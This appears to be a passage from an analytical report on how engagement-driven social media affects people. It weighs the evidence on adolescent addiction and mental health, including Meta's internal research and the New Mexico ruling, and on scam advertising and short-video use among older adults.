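*Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025), from the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority, reports an experiment in which 269 people aged 13 to 17 installed an app that recorded their social media use for two weeks and then intervened for four. One group had to wait six seconds whenever they opened a social media app, and their use fell by 36%. A second group had to enter how long they planned to stay, and their use fell by 31%. A third group was asked why they were there every fifth time they opened an app, and their use hardly changed. The experiment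 had no untreated group, but the third group's results make it unlikely that use was falling anyway.

The first group opened the apps 59% less often, even though the wait was only six seconds. Many of the lost visits were probably habitual ones that the teenagers did not much want. Their satisfaction with social media did not change, and they did not feel more in control of the apps despite using them less. Asking for a plan reduced use by 36% among those with low self-control and by 25% among those with high self-control.

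### Teenagers' problematic use

An internal Meta presentation from August 2022, "Late Night Use", stated that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed "behaviors associated with problematic use", and that 7.4% were using the app late at night, at times likely to displace sleep for most people. The New Mexico judgment, which quotes both figures, does not specify which behaviours made up the 18.3%. That figure measures warning signs and can't be read as a rate of addiction, but Meta could observe behaviour that outside researchers have to ask users about.

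Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health*, followed 4,285 American children for four years from an average age of 10. From the second year, the children answered questions about addictive use. Signs of addictive use include loss of control and interference with school or home life (NewYork-Presbyterian, *JAMA Study Links Addictive Screen Use to Suicidal Behavior in Adolescents*). Nearly a third followed a path of increasing addictive use of social media. Their risk of suicidal behaviour was 2.14 times that of children whose addictive use stayed low. Total screen time at the start of the study was not associated with any of the outcomes.

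This supports measuring loss of control as well as hours, but the comparison gives addictive use an advantage as a predictor. The researchers measured screen time at about age 10 but addictive use up to the fourth year, when they also measured the outcomes. Grund and Luciana, who used the same cohort, describe screen time at about age 10 as minimal. Hours at age 13 might have been a better predictor. The psychologist Amy Orben, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at addictive screen use*, adds that something else, such as poor self-control, could lead to both problems with technology and poor mental health.

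### The dispute over the word

Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood (2025) argue that most frequent use is habit, and that calling it addiction does harm. In their survey of 380 American Instagram users with an average age of 44, about 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction (Nature Asia, *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction*, 2025). The researchers also counted 4,383 American news articles from a three-year period that mentioned "social media addiction" and 50 that mentioned "social media habit". In a second sample of 824 users, those prompted to think of their use as an addiction felt less control over it and blamed both themselves and the platform more.

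The prompt shows that the word can affect how people feel, at least briefly. It doesn't show that news coverage produced the 18%, or that people who avoid the word then use Instagram less. The 2% is about eight people, none of them teenagers.

A laboratory study also casts doubt on the comparison with drugs. People addicted to a drug typically want it more without enjoying it more, and keep seeking it after it becomes less rewarding. Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026), in *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, looked for these signs by letting people exert effort to earn time on TikTok. In the first experiment, 95 young adults were no more willing to work for TikTok than for Netflix. In the second, 122 people who felt addicted to TikTok were no more willing to work for it than 113 people who did not feel addicted, and no more persistent when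 the researchers removed its colour and sound.

The evidence on willingness to work is weak, because the data were only about 1.5 times as likely if the two groups were equally willing as if they differed. Gunschera and colleagues tested only three of the many signs of addiction, and emphasise that the distress people report is real. Their results count against treating TikTok as a drug, but people can fail to keep to their own limits without being motivated in the way drug users are.

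Jacqueline Nesi, the psychologist whose list of engagement features appeared earlier, would keep the word "addiction" for the few people who can't stop despite serious impairment. In comments quoted in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), an opinion piece, she argues that using the word narrowly strengthens the case for holding platforms accountable, because applying it to average users turns a design problem into one of individual diagnosis. Allcott and colleagues' results fit her view that design and diagnosis are separate questions, since a product can take up far more time than its users would choose even if few of them are ill.

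### Why estimates range from 2% to almost half

Published figures differ mainly because studies measure different things. At the high end, Scimex's *Addictive screen use, not screen time, linked to worse mental health* reports that almost half of the young people in Xiao and colleagues' study were "highly addicted" to their phones. A survey of 18,900 Chinese teenagers, cited in *The Relationship Between Excessive Screen Time, Self‐Harm, and Suicidal Behavior in Adolescents*, put phone addiction at 26.2%.

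| People | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| American adults on Instagram (Nature Asia) | Symptoms suggesting a risk of addiction | 2% |
| The same adults | Agreeing at least somewhat that they were addicted | 18% |
| Teenagers on Instagram in a given week (Meta) | Behaviours associated with problematic use | 18.3% |
| Chinese teenagers | Score on a phone addiction questionnaire | 26.2% |
| American adults with Android phones (Allcott and colleagues) | At least one more severe symptom, often or always | 41% |
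| American children and teenagers (Scimex) | Membership of the "high" phone group | Almost half |

Xiao and colleagues used a statistical method to group children by how their answers changed over time. "High" is relative to the other children and is not based on a clinical threshold.

The choice of threshold matters a great deal, even when researchers use the same questionnaire. The most widely used one, the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, has six questions scored from 1 to 5. Suppose a girl answers "sometimes" (3) to four of them and "very rarely" (1) to two, for a total of 14. Researchers who count anyone scoring at least 3 on four questions would include her, but those who require a total of 19 or 24 would not.

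Questionnaires also overcount rare conditions. Suppose 2% of users have a disabling compulsion, and a questionnaire flags 90% of them and 10% of everyone else. It will flag 11.6% of all users (1.8% correctly and 9.8% wrongly), which is nearly six times the true share. About five in six of the people it flags will not have the compulsion.

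## Harm to adolescents

A girl who scrolls until 2 a.m. against her own wishes has lost control of her evening, but whether the scrolling also makes her ill is a separate question. Public debate about it tends to run three claims together:

- Social media caused much of the decline in teenagers' mental health since about 2010.
- Social media makes the average teenager's mental health worse.
- Social media seriously harms a minority of teenagers.

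The third claim could be true even if the first two were false. Suppose social media worsens the mental health of 5% of teenagers by a full standard deviation and does not affect the rest. The average effect is then 0.05 SD, which sounds trivial even though one teenager in twenty is much worse off. If social media also improves the mental health of another 25% by 0.2 SD each, the average effect is zero.

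To test the claim about the average, researchers need to compare similar teenagers with and without social media, ideally by assigning them at random. To test for serious harm to a minority, they need to make the same comparison among the teenagers most at risk and measure outcomes such as diagnosed illness. The claim about the decline requires evidence that the effect is large enough to explain the decline, that it came at the right time and in the right countries, and that other changes don't explain the decline instead.

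Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, two leading critics of social media, draw a similar distinction in After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence* between the "historical trends question" and the "product safety question", which asks whether ordinary use exposes children to unreasonable risk. They argue that parents and legislators urgently need an answer only to the second. This is correct but incomplete, because a product can be unsafe by harming most users slightly or by harming a few badly, and the evidence for each differs.

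### What surveys show

Heavy users of social media are on average less happy than light users. *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of more than 270,000 15- and 16-year-olds in 47 countries. Girls in Western Europe who used social media for over seven hours a day rated their lives almost a point lower, on a scale from 0 to 10, than those who used it for less than an hour. The gap for boys was almost half a point in Western Europe and close to zero elsewhere. Ratings varied widely among the heaviest users, who were also more likely than light users to give their lives a perfect 10.

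Researchers disagree about whether such associations are large, partly because they report them in different ways. One much-cited analysis of 226 studies, by Jeff Hancock and colleagues, found almost no correlation (0.01) between social media use and a broad measure of well-being, but correlations of 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety. A correlation of 0.13 means social media use accounts for less than 2% of the variation in depression. But in a British study of 10,904 14-year-olds, those who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one. These results are compatible because comparing the heaviest users with the lightest makes the difference look large, even though most of the variation in depression comes from other things.

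Most of these surveys rely on symptom questionnaires. According to *Navigating the Algorithm*, a 2026 review, only 11% of the studies in an earlier systematic review included adolescents with diagnosed disorders. *Social media use in adolescents with and without mental health conditions* (Fassi, Ferguson and colleagues, 2025) used a national survey of 3,340 people aged 11 to 19 in England. Clinical raters had assessed each participant in 2017, and 519 had at least one condition. The table gives differences from adolescents without a condition, in standard deviations. "Internalising" conditions include anxiety, depression and eating disorders.

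| What adolescents reported | Any condition | Internalising condition |
|---|---|---|
| Time on social media | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Comparing themselves with others online | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Spending longer than they meant to | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Likes and comments affecting their mood | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Happiness with their number of online friends | −0.37 | −0.45 |

Adolescents with conditions such as attention deficit hyperactivity disorder also spent more time on social media (0.31), but did not differ meaningfully on the other measures. So two teenagers with the same screen time may have quite different experiences, and one may feel much worse than the other after a post that gets few likes.

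Fassi and colleagues took all their measurements at one time, so they draw no causal conclusion. Heavy use might lead to depression, or a depressed girl might spend more time on her phone because she can't face her friends.

### Which comes first

Studies that follow the same people over time can help with this problem. In a chapter for Helliwell and colleagues, Haidt and Rausch cite a study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15 in which heavy social media use predicted later symptoms of anxiety and depression. They also cite research on the American cohort from the addictive-use study described earlier. In that cohort, increases in social media use came before increases in depression, while earlier anxiety and depression did not predict later use.

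The psychologist Candice Odgers, a prominent sceptic, has argued in *Nature* that the problems usually come first, and that young people who are already struggling use social media more, or differently. Haidt and Rausch respond that the three studies she cited don't support this. They acknowledge that some studies find effects in both directions.

Even if phone use comes before depression, it may not be the cause. A girl who falls out with her friends in March might spend April on her phone and be depressed by June. In a study that recorded only her hours on the phone and her mood, the phone would appear to have made her depressed.

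### The arrival of Facebook at colleges

Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) got around this problem by using the way Facebook spread. Between 2004 and 2006 it opened at some American colleges before others, for reasons that had little to do with changes in students' moods. Braghieri and colleagues compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges still waiting for it:

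effect = (after − before, with Facebook) − (after − before, without Facebook)

Subtracting the change in mental health at colleges without Facebook from the change at colleges that had gained access removes the effects of anything that affected all students, such as a recession. The method assumes that both groups of colleges would otherwise have followed the same trend. By this estimate, Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, with the clearest effects on depression. Other results suggested that a likely reason was students comparing themselves unfavourably with fellow students.

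This is some of the best evidence that social media can damage mental health, but we can learn little from it about engagement ranking. Facebook had no central feed until September 2006, so before then students had to visit one another's profiles to see what was new.

Other researchers have used the spread of high-speed internet in the same way. Studies in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States found that mental health worsened after it arrived, especially among young women and girls. The Italian study used hospital diagnoses, which are less open to bias than people's reports of their own moods. But another American study found that broadband improved well-being between 2000 and 2008, probably by bringing jobs. Broadband also gives people access to games, pornography and online shopping, so these studies are less direct evidence about social media than the Facebook study.

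### Paying people to stop

Researchers can also ask randomly chosen people to give up social media. The largest such experiment involved about 35,000 people, according to PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out if Quitting Instagram Makes You* (2025). Allcott, Stroud, Tucker and co-authors (2025) had some participants deactivate Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 American election, while a comparison group did so for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 SD among those who left Facebook for longer, and by 0.041 SD among those who left Instagram for longer. The Facebook effect would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

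The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) pointed out that the Instagram result was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. The Instagram effect seemed to come from women under 25 and the Facebook effect from people over 35, but Allcott and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory. It gives reason to study young women separately but does not yet show that they benefit more.

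Smaller experiments tend to find larger effects. Haidt and Rausch cite a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials, with 5,544 participants, in which cutting down on social media reduced depression by 0.19 standard deviations (SD) and anxiety by 0.28 SD. Another meta-analysis, by the psychologist Chris Ferguson, of 27 studies found an average effect of 0.088 SD (confidence interval −0.018 to 0.197). A re-analysis of Ferguson's data found that breaks of under a week made people feel worse (−0.175 SD), perhaps because they missed the apps, while longer breaks made them feel better (0.156 SD).

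Separating weekend-long breaks from month-long ones is reasonable, but the critics did so after the results were known. Small trials are also more likely to be published if their results are striking, and the average trial in the larger meta-analysis had only about 170 participants. The much bigger Facebook and Instagram experiment is a better guide to the average effect on adults, although it may understate the effect of quitting altogether because the comparison group also took a week off.

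People who are already unwell may benefit more from cutting back on social media. In one trial of 220 distressed Americans aged 17 to 25, half were limited to an hour of social media a day for three weeks, while the rest carried on as usual. The limited group's depression, anxiety and fear of missing out decreased compared with the other half's, and they slept better.

### Project Mercury

In 2020, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on an experiment code-named "Project Mercury", according to *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), a Reuters report in Insurance Journal. Internal documents recorded that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves with others less. Haidt and Rausch say this result came from pilot tests for a planned month-long study of Facebook and Instagram.

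According to a court filing by American school districts, Meta then stopped the work and dismissed the findings as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. One employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that staying silent would be like what tobacco companies had done. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed. According to Firstpost, an Indian news site, he also explained that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they left.

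Stone has identified a real weakness, which affects nearly every experiment of this kind. Participants know they have given up Instagram, so those who expect to feel better may report that they do. But this was a reason to run a better study, perhaps one that tracked sleep or compared people with different expectations, and Meta was better placed than anyone else to run it. The accounts from Reuters and from Haidt and Rausch give no sample size or effect size, so Project Mercury adds little to the published trials as a measure of harm and is more important as evidence of what Meta knew.

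### Few trials in under-18s

Most participants in these experiments were adults, many of them university students. Jesper Schmidt-Persson and colleagues (2024) studied 181 Danish children and teenagers from 89 families. Half the families cut leisure screen use to three hours a week per person for two weeks, and their children's emotional and behavioural difficulties fell by about half a standard deviation more than the other children's. This is a large effect, but the families gave up almost all screen entertainment, and the parents who rated the children knew which group they were in. The more recent Danish experiment with 13- to 17-year-olds, described in the previous section, showed that a six-second delay reduces use but did not show that it improves health.

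In January 2026, Amy Orben, Dan Lewer and colleagues announced a trial with about 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15 in Bradford, northern England. Whole year groups will reduce their social media use together, so that pupils who log off do not miss what their classmates are doing online.

### Why ranking is hard to isolate

People who delete Instagram lose the ranked feed along with like counts, notifications, strangers' comments and friends' messages, and they get back an hour or two a day. If they feel better, researchers can't tell from a deletion experiment which of these changes was responsible.

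To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers would need to give randomly chosen teenagers the same app with the posts in a different order and track their health for months. Outsiders mostly can't do this, especially on phones, though platforms can do it easily. The chronological-feed tests described earlier are close to this design, but their published results mainly concern adults' activity, the content they saw and their politics. Researchers would also have to decide whether to hold time on the app constant. If ranking harms teenagers by keeping them up late, an experiment that did so would miss the effect.

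Helliwell and colleagues report that, in survey data from Latin America, people who used platforms designed for keeping in touch were happier, while heavy users of platforms with algorithmic feeds tended to be less happy. This is consistent with the theory that ranking is part of the problem, but the same pattern could also appear if people with many friends spent their time messaging and people with few friends watched videos.

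### Sleep, body image and self-harm

The case for harm is simplest for sleep, because watching videos can take the place of sleep. The trial with distressed young people found that sleep improved, and one study of American broadband linked its arrival to shorter sleep among boys. But an hour of late-night phone use does not necessarily mean an hour less sleep, because some teenagers pick up their phones when they are already lying awake.

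In the same broadband study, girls became more dissatisfied with their bodies and experienced more cyberbullying. Evidence on body image repeatedly points to social comparison, which appears in the Facebook college study, Project Mercury and Fassi and colleagues' results for internalising conditions. Girls compared themselves with their classmates long before Instagram, but a feed can show them the most admired bodies from millions of accounts.

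In a 2023 survey cited by the New Mexico First Judicial District Court, high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 25% more likely to have attempted suicide than those who used it less. The state also recorded concerns related to social media or technology in 27.8% of suicides among children aged 5 to 17 between 2020 and 2022. The recorded concerns did not necessarily cause the suicides, and the survey can't separate the effects of social media from those of problems the students already had.

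Randomised trials are unlikely to settle whether social media seriously harms a minority of teenagers. Suppose 2% of teenagers would attempt suicide in a year, and cutting down on social media would reduce this to 1.5%. A trial would need more than 20,000 teenagers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An effect this size would matter greatly to parents, yet it could have gone undetected in every experiment so far. Researchers therefore have to rely more on clinical records, platform data and individual cases such as Molly Russell's.

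The cause of some harms is clear without such statistics, as when a boy is distressed because a stranger has obtained a sexual image of him and is blackmailing him with it. Between 3.5% and 5% of children experience this kind of blackmail before adulthood, according to the U.S. *Surgeon General's Warning on the Harms of Screen Use* (2026). Engagement optimisation is responsible for only some of these cases, such as those in which a recommender introduced the stranger to the child.

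### What some teenagers gain

The same apps help many young people. The Surgeon General's 2023 advisory reported that 58% of adolescents said social media made them feel more accepted, and 67% said it gave them people who could support them through tough times. The advisory also noted that social media can offer gay, bisexual and transgender teenagers friendship and support, and that seven in ten girls of colour reported seeing positive content about their race.

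These benefits matter most to teenagers who can't find company nearby. The New Mexico judge ruled against Meta but accepted that social media helps marginalised people form communities when they lack supportive or even safe ones offline. In one clinical sample that Fassi and colleagues cite, adolescents who used social media less, including for messaging, had more suicidal thoughts over the following month. They may have withdrawn from their friends because they were getting worse, but it would be rash to assume that cutting such teenagers off from social media is safe.

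The benefits, like the harms, are those of social media as a whole. For example, a gay fifteen-year-old in a small town needs to be able to find and talk to other people like him. He may not need autoplay for that, but a recommender could be how he found them.

### How New Mexico counted the harm

In the New Mexico case, Zachary Ward, an expert for the state who specialises in health and decision science, analysed a 2023 survey of the state's pupils along with the medical literature. He estimated that 21% of children aged 11 to 17 with at least one mental health concern would not have had it without social media. By his estimate, these children make up one in ten of all children that age.

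Together, these figures imply that nearly half of the children had a "concern" (0.10/0.21 ≈ 0.48), three times the share with a diagnosable condition in Fassi and colleagues' English sample. Ward's category evidently covered much more than illness. His estimates for particular problems ranged from 15% for sleeping less than eight hours, through 26% for symptoms of depression, to 40% for disordered eating among middle school pupils.

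Such a figure is an attributable fraction, the share of cases that would disappear if nobody had been exposed to a suspected cause. The standard formula is:

AF = p(RR − 1) / [1 + p(RR − 1)]

Here p is the share of people exposed, and RR, the relative risk, is the exposed group's risk divided by everyone else's. Suppose half of 1,000 teenagers use social media heavily, and 30% of the heavy users are depressed, compared with 20% of the others. Then p is 0.5, RR is 1.5, and there are 150 + 100 = 250 cases of depression. The formula gives 0.25/1.25, or 20%. If the heavy users' risk were also 20%, we would expect 200 cases, which is 50, or 20%, fewer.

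The calculation assumes that, without heavy use, the first group would have been just like the second. The survey can't confirm this. If heavy users were lonelier to begin with, more of them would have been depressed anyway.

| Heavy users who would have been depressed anyway | Cases caused by heavy use | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 20% |
| 25% | 25 | 10% |
| 30% | 0 | 0% |

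All three rows fit the same survey results. Ward adjusted for the confounding factors that the survey recorded, which helps, but could not adjust for unmeasured ones.

The attributable fraction also depends on the cut-off researchers use to define a problem. Suppose scores for depressive symptoms are normally distributed, a quarter of teenagers score above the cut-off, and social media has raised everyone's score by 0.2 SD. Without social media, about 19% would score above the cut-off, so the attributable fraction is about 24%, even though each teenager's score has changed only slightly. If the effect is 0.05 SD, roughly what the large deactivation experiment found in adults, the fraction is about 6%. Ward's figures are therefore plausible if the smaller trials are right and their results apply to teenagers, but too high if the largest trial is closer to the truth.

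Attributable fractions can add up to more than 100%, because a girl might become depressed only through a combination of bullying, poor sleep and Instagram, and removing any one of them would have prevented it. Even if Ward's 21% is correct, other causes could therefore account for more than 79%. The figure also covers all social media, and American teenagers are more likely to use YouTube and TikTok daily than Instagram. It does not isolate Meta's share, or the part of that share due to Meta's ranking.

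Meta called Laurence Steinberg, whose research on self-restraint appeared earlier, along with Randy Auerbach and Michael Baiocchi. They testified that scientific studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health problems. Another Meta expert, Justin McCrary, criticised Ward's analysis, but the judge found Ward's conclusions reasonable and McCrary's own presentation of the data incomplete. The judge held that the other three had applied a "restrictive analysis" that left out relevant evidence, including what clinicians saw. The judge concluded that Meta's platforms were a substantial contributing factor in the state's youth mental health crisis.

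The two sides were partly answering different questions. Scientists may withhold judgment until a study rules out other explanations, but a civil court has to decide on the evidence it has, and under New Mexico law a cause does not have to be the only one. The judge was right that no single study design can settle the matter, but considering studies together helps only when they have different weaknesses. Ten surveys that all fail to measure loneliness can agree and still be wrong. The college study and the trials therefore support the finding that social media contributes to harm better than they support the figure of 21%. The judge did not rely on that figure alone, and wrote that even setting the percentages aside, Meta's practices would probably increase anxiety, depression and sleep loss.

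### Did social media cause the decline?

The sceptics' strongest argument is that social media is popular almost everywhere, but young people's well-being has fallen only in some regions. Helliwell and colleagues report that it has declined since 2006–2010 only in Western Europe and in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand taken together. In regions with about 90% of the world's population, people under 25 now rate their lives higher than before, either outright or relative to older adults. Social media use is heavy in Latin America, yet young people there are happy.

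Other influences also seem to be stronger than social media use. For girls in Britain and Ireland, moving from a low to a high sense of belonging at school was associated with a gain in life satisfaction four times as large as that associated with moving from high to low social media use. The American National Academies list gun violence, poverty, social unrest, isolation and changes in parental attitudes among the proposed explanations for the decline.

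Even Ward's estimate would leave much of the rise in New Mexico unexplained. Major depressive episodes among young people there more than doubled between 2013–14 and 2022–23, so the increase makes up more than half of recent cases. If social media caused 26% of recent cases and none of the earlier ones, it would account for at most about half of the increase. Many teenagers already used social media in 2013, so its share would be smaller.

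Haidt and Rausch argue instead from the number of people affected. They estimate that 39 million Americans aged 10 to 19 use social media, so if 10% use it problematically, that is nearly four million people. Harm to that many people is certainly a public health problem. But problematic use is not the same as depression, and the number harmed does not show why national rates rose when they did.

A better argument that social media harms adolescents concerns its effect on whole groups. In a trial, someone who quits while her friends stay may feel left out. If everyone quit, they might start meeting in person again. Research summarised by Helliwell and colleagues found that many young people would want a significant sum to give up Instagram and TikTok, yet would pay to have the apps removed from their whole community. Trials of individuals could therefore underestimate what social media has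 done to a generation. CSMaP's *Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* describes a 23-country experiment that is collecting data throughout 2026. It may show whether the effects of cutting down really differ between countries, but it can't show what would happen in a school where nobody has an account.

### How governments read the evidence

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) released the Surgeon General's warning on 20 May 2026, while the post of surgeon general was vacant (The Star, *A vacant surgeon general’s office issues a warning about screen time*, 2026). The warning covers all screens, including televisions and chatbots, for everyone up to 18. It links heavier use to poor sleep, depression, body dissatisfaction and self-harm. It acknowledges that most of the evidence is observational, that findings are mixed and that no systematic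 review was done for it. It recommends action anyway, on the precautionary principle that children can't wait for complete evidence.

That reasoning is sound for measures with little downside, such as keeping phones out of bedrooms overnight. It is less convincing for measures that would cut some teenagers off from their main source of support, because those measures could also cause harm. The warning is a judgment about what to do under uncertainty and does not independently confirm that social media causes illness.

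The UK government's *Feasibility Study of Methods and Data to Understand the Impact of Smartphones* (2025), published in January 2026, includes an umbrella review (a review of existing reviews) of how time spent on social media, smartphones and AI chat apps relates to adolescents' mental health. It then assesses seven ways of getting better evidence, from interviews to natural experiments and randomised trials, so that ministers can decide which research to commission.

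Official reports can also differ because they draw on different studies. In another chapter of the *World Happiness Report*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski compared three prominent reports on social media and adolescent mental health. The reports cited similar kinds of research, but less than 1% of their sources overlapped.

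## Harm to older adults

Researchers know far less about how engagement-ranked products affect older adults than about how they affect teenagers. Older people took up smartphones later, although in some countries nearly all now have one. In South Korea, 96% of people aged 60 and over use smartphones, according to a Gallup Korea poll cited in Kim's *60대 이상 96%가 스마트폰 쓰지만* (2026) ("96% of over-60s use smartphones, but"). In Spain, 96.3% of people aged 65 to 74 were online in 2025, according to Emarat Al Youm's *إدمان كبار السن على «مواقع التواصل» يثير مخاوف حول العالم* (2026) ("Older people's addiction to social media raises fears around the world").

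Few studies have included older people. The Digital Addiction experiment, for example, had no participants over 64. *Health correlates and health-related outcomes associated with smartphone-related addictive behaviors* (Jiang, Yao and Wu, 2026) searched nine databases for research on people aged 60 or over and found only 22 studies. Eighteen collected data at only one point in time, and all 22 came from Asia, Brazil or Turkey. Lawsuits about teenagers have made public Meta's internal research on that age group, but no comparable litigation has done so for older users.

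### Scam advertisements

Someone who clicks on an advertisement for a fake investment scheme tends to see more such advertisements, because advertising auctions take account of how each user is likely to respond. Meta staff noted this effect in internal documents that Jeff Horwitz described in a November 2025 Reuters article, reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

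According to the documents, Meta also bans suspicious advertisers only if its software estimates at least a 95% chance that they are committing fraud. Suspected scammers below that threshold, even those with a 90% chance, can keep advertising but must pay more to win each auction. A lower threshold would stop more scammers but also block more honest businesses.

Suppose a shop bids $1 per click, a fraudster bids $2, and the platform shows the advertisement it expects to earn more from. The penalty halves the value of the fraudster's bid. The table gives the value of each bid per thousand showings, using invented click rates.

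| Viewer | Chance of clicking: shop, scam | Shop | Scam without penalty | Scam with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical user | 1%, 0.8% | $10 | $16 | $8 |
| User who has clicked on scams before | 1%, 2.4% | $10 | $48 | $24 |

The penalty protects typical users, but people who have clicked on scam advertisements before still see them. A policy like this could reduce the total number of scam advertisements while doing little for the people most likely to fall for them.

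Late in 2024, Meta projected that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. Staff also estimated that its platforms showed 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, meaning ones with clear signs of fraud, and earned about $7 billion a year from them. More than three billion people use Meta's apps daily, so each sees four or five of these advertisements on average, but people who click on them probably see many more. According to Horwitz, the team vetting suspicious advertisers in early 2025 was not allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue.

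Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said that the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said that 0.15% was not a hard limit, that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that the higher auction prices had reduced scam reports and slightly reduced advertising revenue. The fall in reports is encouraging, but people can't report a scam they don't recognise, and someone with dementia may recognise fewer.

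None of these figures is specific to older users, but fraudsters can target older people directly. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warns that scammers buy advertisements and use the same tools as real businesses to target people by age, interests or shopping habits. The advertisements can be convincing. Which?, a British consumer organisation, describes an investment scam that used deepfakes of the prime minister, Keir Starmer. Its promoters spent more than £21,000 on over 250 advertisements in a month.

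### Fraud losses by age

In 2025, Americans reported losing $2.1 billion to scams that began on social media, eight times as much as in 2020. Every age group under 80 lost more money this way than through any other form of contact, according to Techwalla's *FTC Social Media Scams 2025*. People aged 80 and over lost the most through phone calls, with social media second.

In 2025, people aged 50 and over reported losing $4.3 billion to fraud of all kinds, compared with $2.3 billion for younger adults, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. Losses reported by people aged 60 and over rose from about $600 million in 2020 to $2.4 billion in 2024. The FTC attributes the rise mainly to reports of losses over $100,000, often from investment, romance or impersonation scams.

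These totals are very uncertain. The losses for the two age groups add up to $6.6 billion, but The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* gives a much higher total, probably because many people don't state their age. The FBI, which collects complaints separately, recorded $7.75 billion in losses among over-60s in 2025, according to HousingWire. Most victims never report fraud. Allowing for this, the FTC estimates that older Americans lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion in 2024, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*.

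Older people usually have more savings to lose, so their larger losses don't show that they are easier to fool. In earlier years of the same data, people in their twenties reported losing money more often than people in their seventies did.

The figures also don't show how much ranking contributed to these scams. A scam that "started on social media" may have begun with an advertisement, a stranger's message or a friend's stolen account. Horwitz describes how Mike Lavery, a former Canadian army officer, lost C$40,000 after someone hijacked a former colleague's Facebook account and used it to promote cryptocurrency. The fraud didn't depend on personalised advertising. Meta could measure the effect of personalisation on fraud by turning it off for a random group of users.

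### Short videos and loss of control

In November 2026, an Edaily reporter met a 90-year-old named Ahn in a Seoul park. Ahn was absorbed in an AI-made short video about conflict between a woman and her mother-in-law (*하루 11시간씩 숏폼 삼매경…노인의 뇌가 위험하다* ["Engrossed in short videos for 11 hours a day: older people's brains are at risk"], 2026).

South Korea's official survey of what it calls smartphone overdependence is little help in judging how common such viewing is at Ahn's age. The 2022 survey covered people aged 3 to 69, according to Statista's *Smartphone overdependence for children South Korea 2022, by age group* (2023). Respondents rate ten statements from 1 to 4, and a total of 24 or more counts as "at risk". Someone who agrees with four statements (3 points each) and mildly disagrees with the other six (2 points each) scores 24, so the category includes many people with fairly mild problems.

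By this measure, people in their sixties are at lower risk than younger people. In 2023, 13.5% of smartphone users in their sixties were at risk, compared with 22.7% of those aged 20 to 59 and 40.1% of teenagers, according to Asia Business Daily's *Tired Parents Say "It's Okay to Watch Short-Form Videos" to Rest*. The figure for people in their sixties was 14.6% in 2019, so it did not rise even though short videos became more popular. By 2025, the rate among teenagers was 43%, DigitalToday reports.

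A Chinese study, *Algorithm-associated digital addiction among older adults* (Li, Yu and Tian, 2026), surveyed 367 people aged 60 and over who used shopping and video apps. It classed a far higher share, 77%, as moderately or severely addicted, using a 16-item questionnaire whose cut-offs few researchers have checked on older people. The study recruited participants partly online and by convenience, which would tend to attract heavy users, so the 77% is not an estimate for older people in general.

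Li and colleagues also report that four kinds of "algorithmic inducement" are associated with addiction. But they measured these inducements by asking people whether they agreed with statements such as "I continue browsing because I anticipate the next recommended video or post". Someone who can't stop scrolling will agree with that statement and also score highly for addiction, so the two questionnaires partly measure the same thing. The study did not record what the apps had recommended.

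In *Relationship Between Short Video Addiction Tendency and Depression Among Rural Older Adults*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a better sampling method. They sampled villages in two Chinese provinces and interviewed 872 short-video users aged 60 and over. The average score for addiction tendency was 12 on a scale from 6 to 42, so most participants reported few signs of it. Higher scores were associated with depression (a correlation of 0.27), eye strain (0.30) and lower sleep efficiency (−0.13), which is the share of time in bed spent asleep.

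Dong and colleagues call these correlations weak, but also write that addiction tendency "affected" depression through eye strain and poor sleep. Interviews at one point in time can't show that effect, since depression may also keep people awake and on their phones.

Jiang, Yao and Wu found the same difficulty throughout the research. Older people with higher addiction scores tend to sleep worse and to be more depressed, anxious and lonely, though one study found no significant link with loneliness. Hours of use are again a poor guide to these problems. Among 172 older smartphone users in a poor Brazilian city, addiction scores correlated with bad sleep, but hours of use did not correlate with any of the health measures.

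The questionnaires may suit retired people badly because many include questions about trouble at school or work. A widow who misses her evening medication because she is watching videos might score lower than a student who misses a lecture. The review found only one study on cognitive decline, which measured reaction times in 100 people, and concluded that the evidence can't support a claim that compulsive phone use causes such decline.

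### False and AI-generated content

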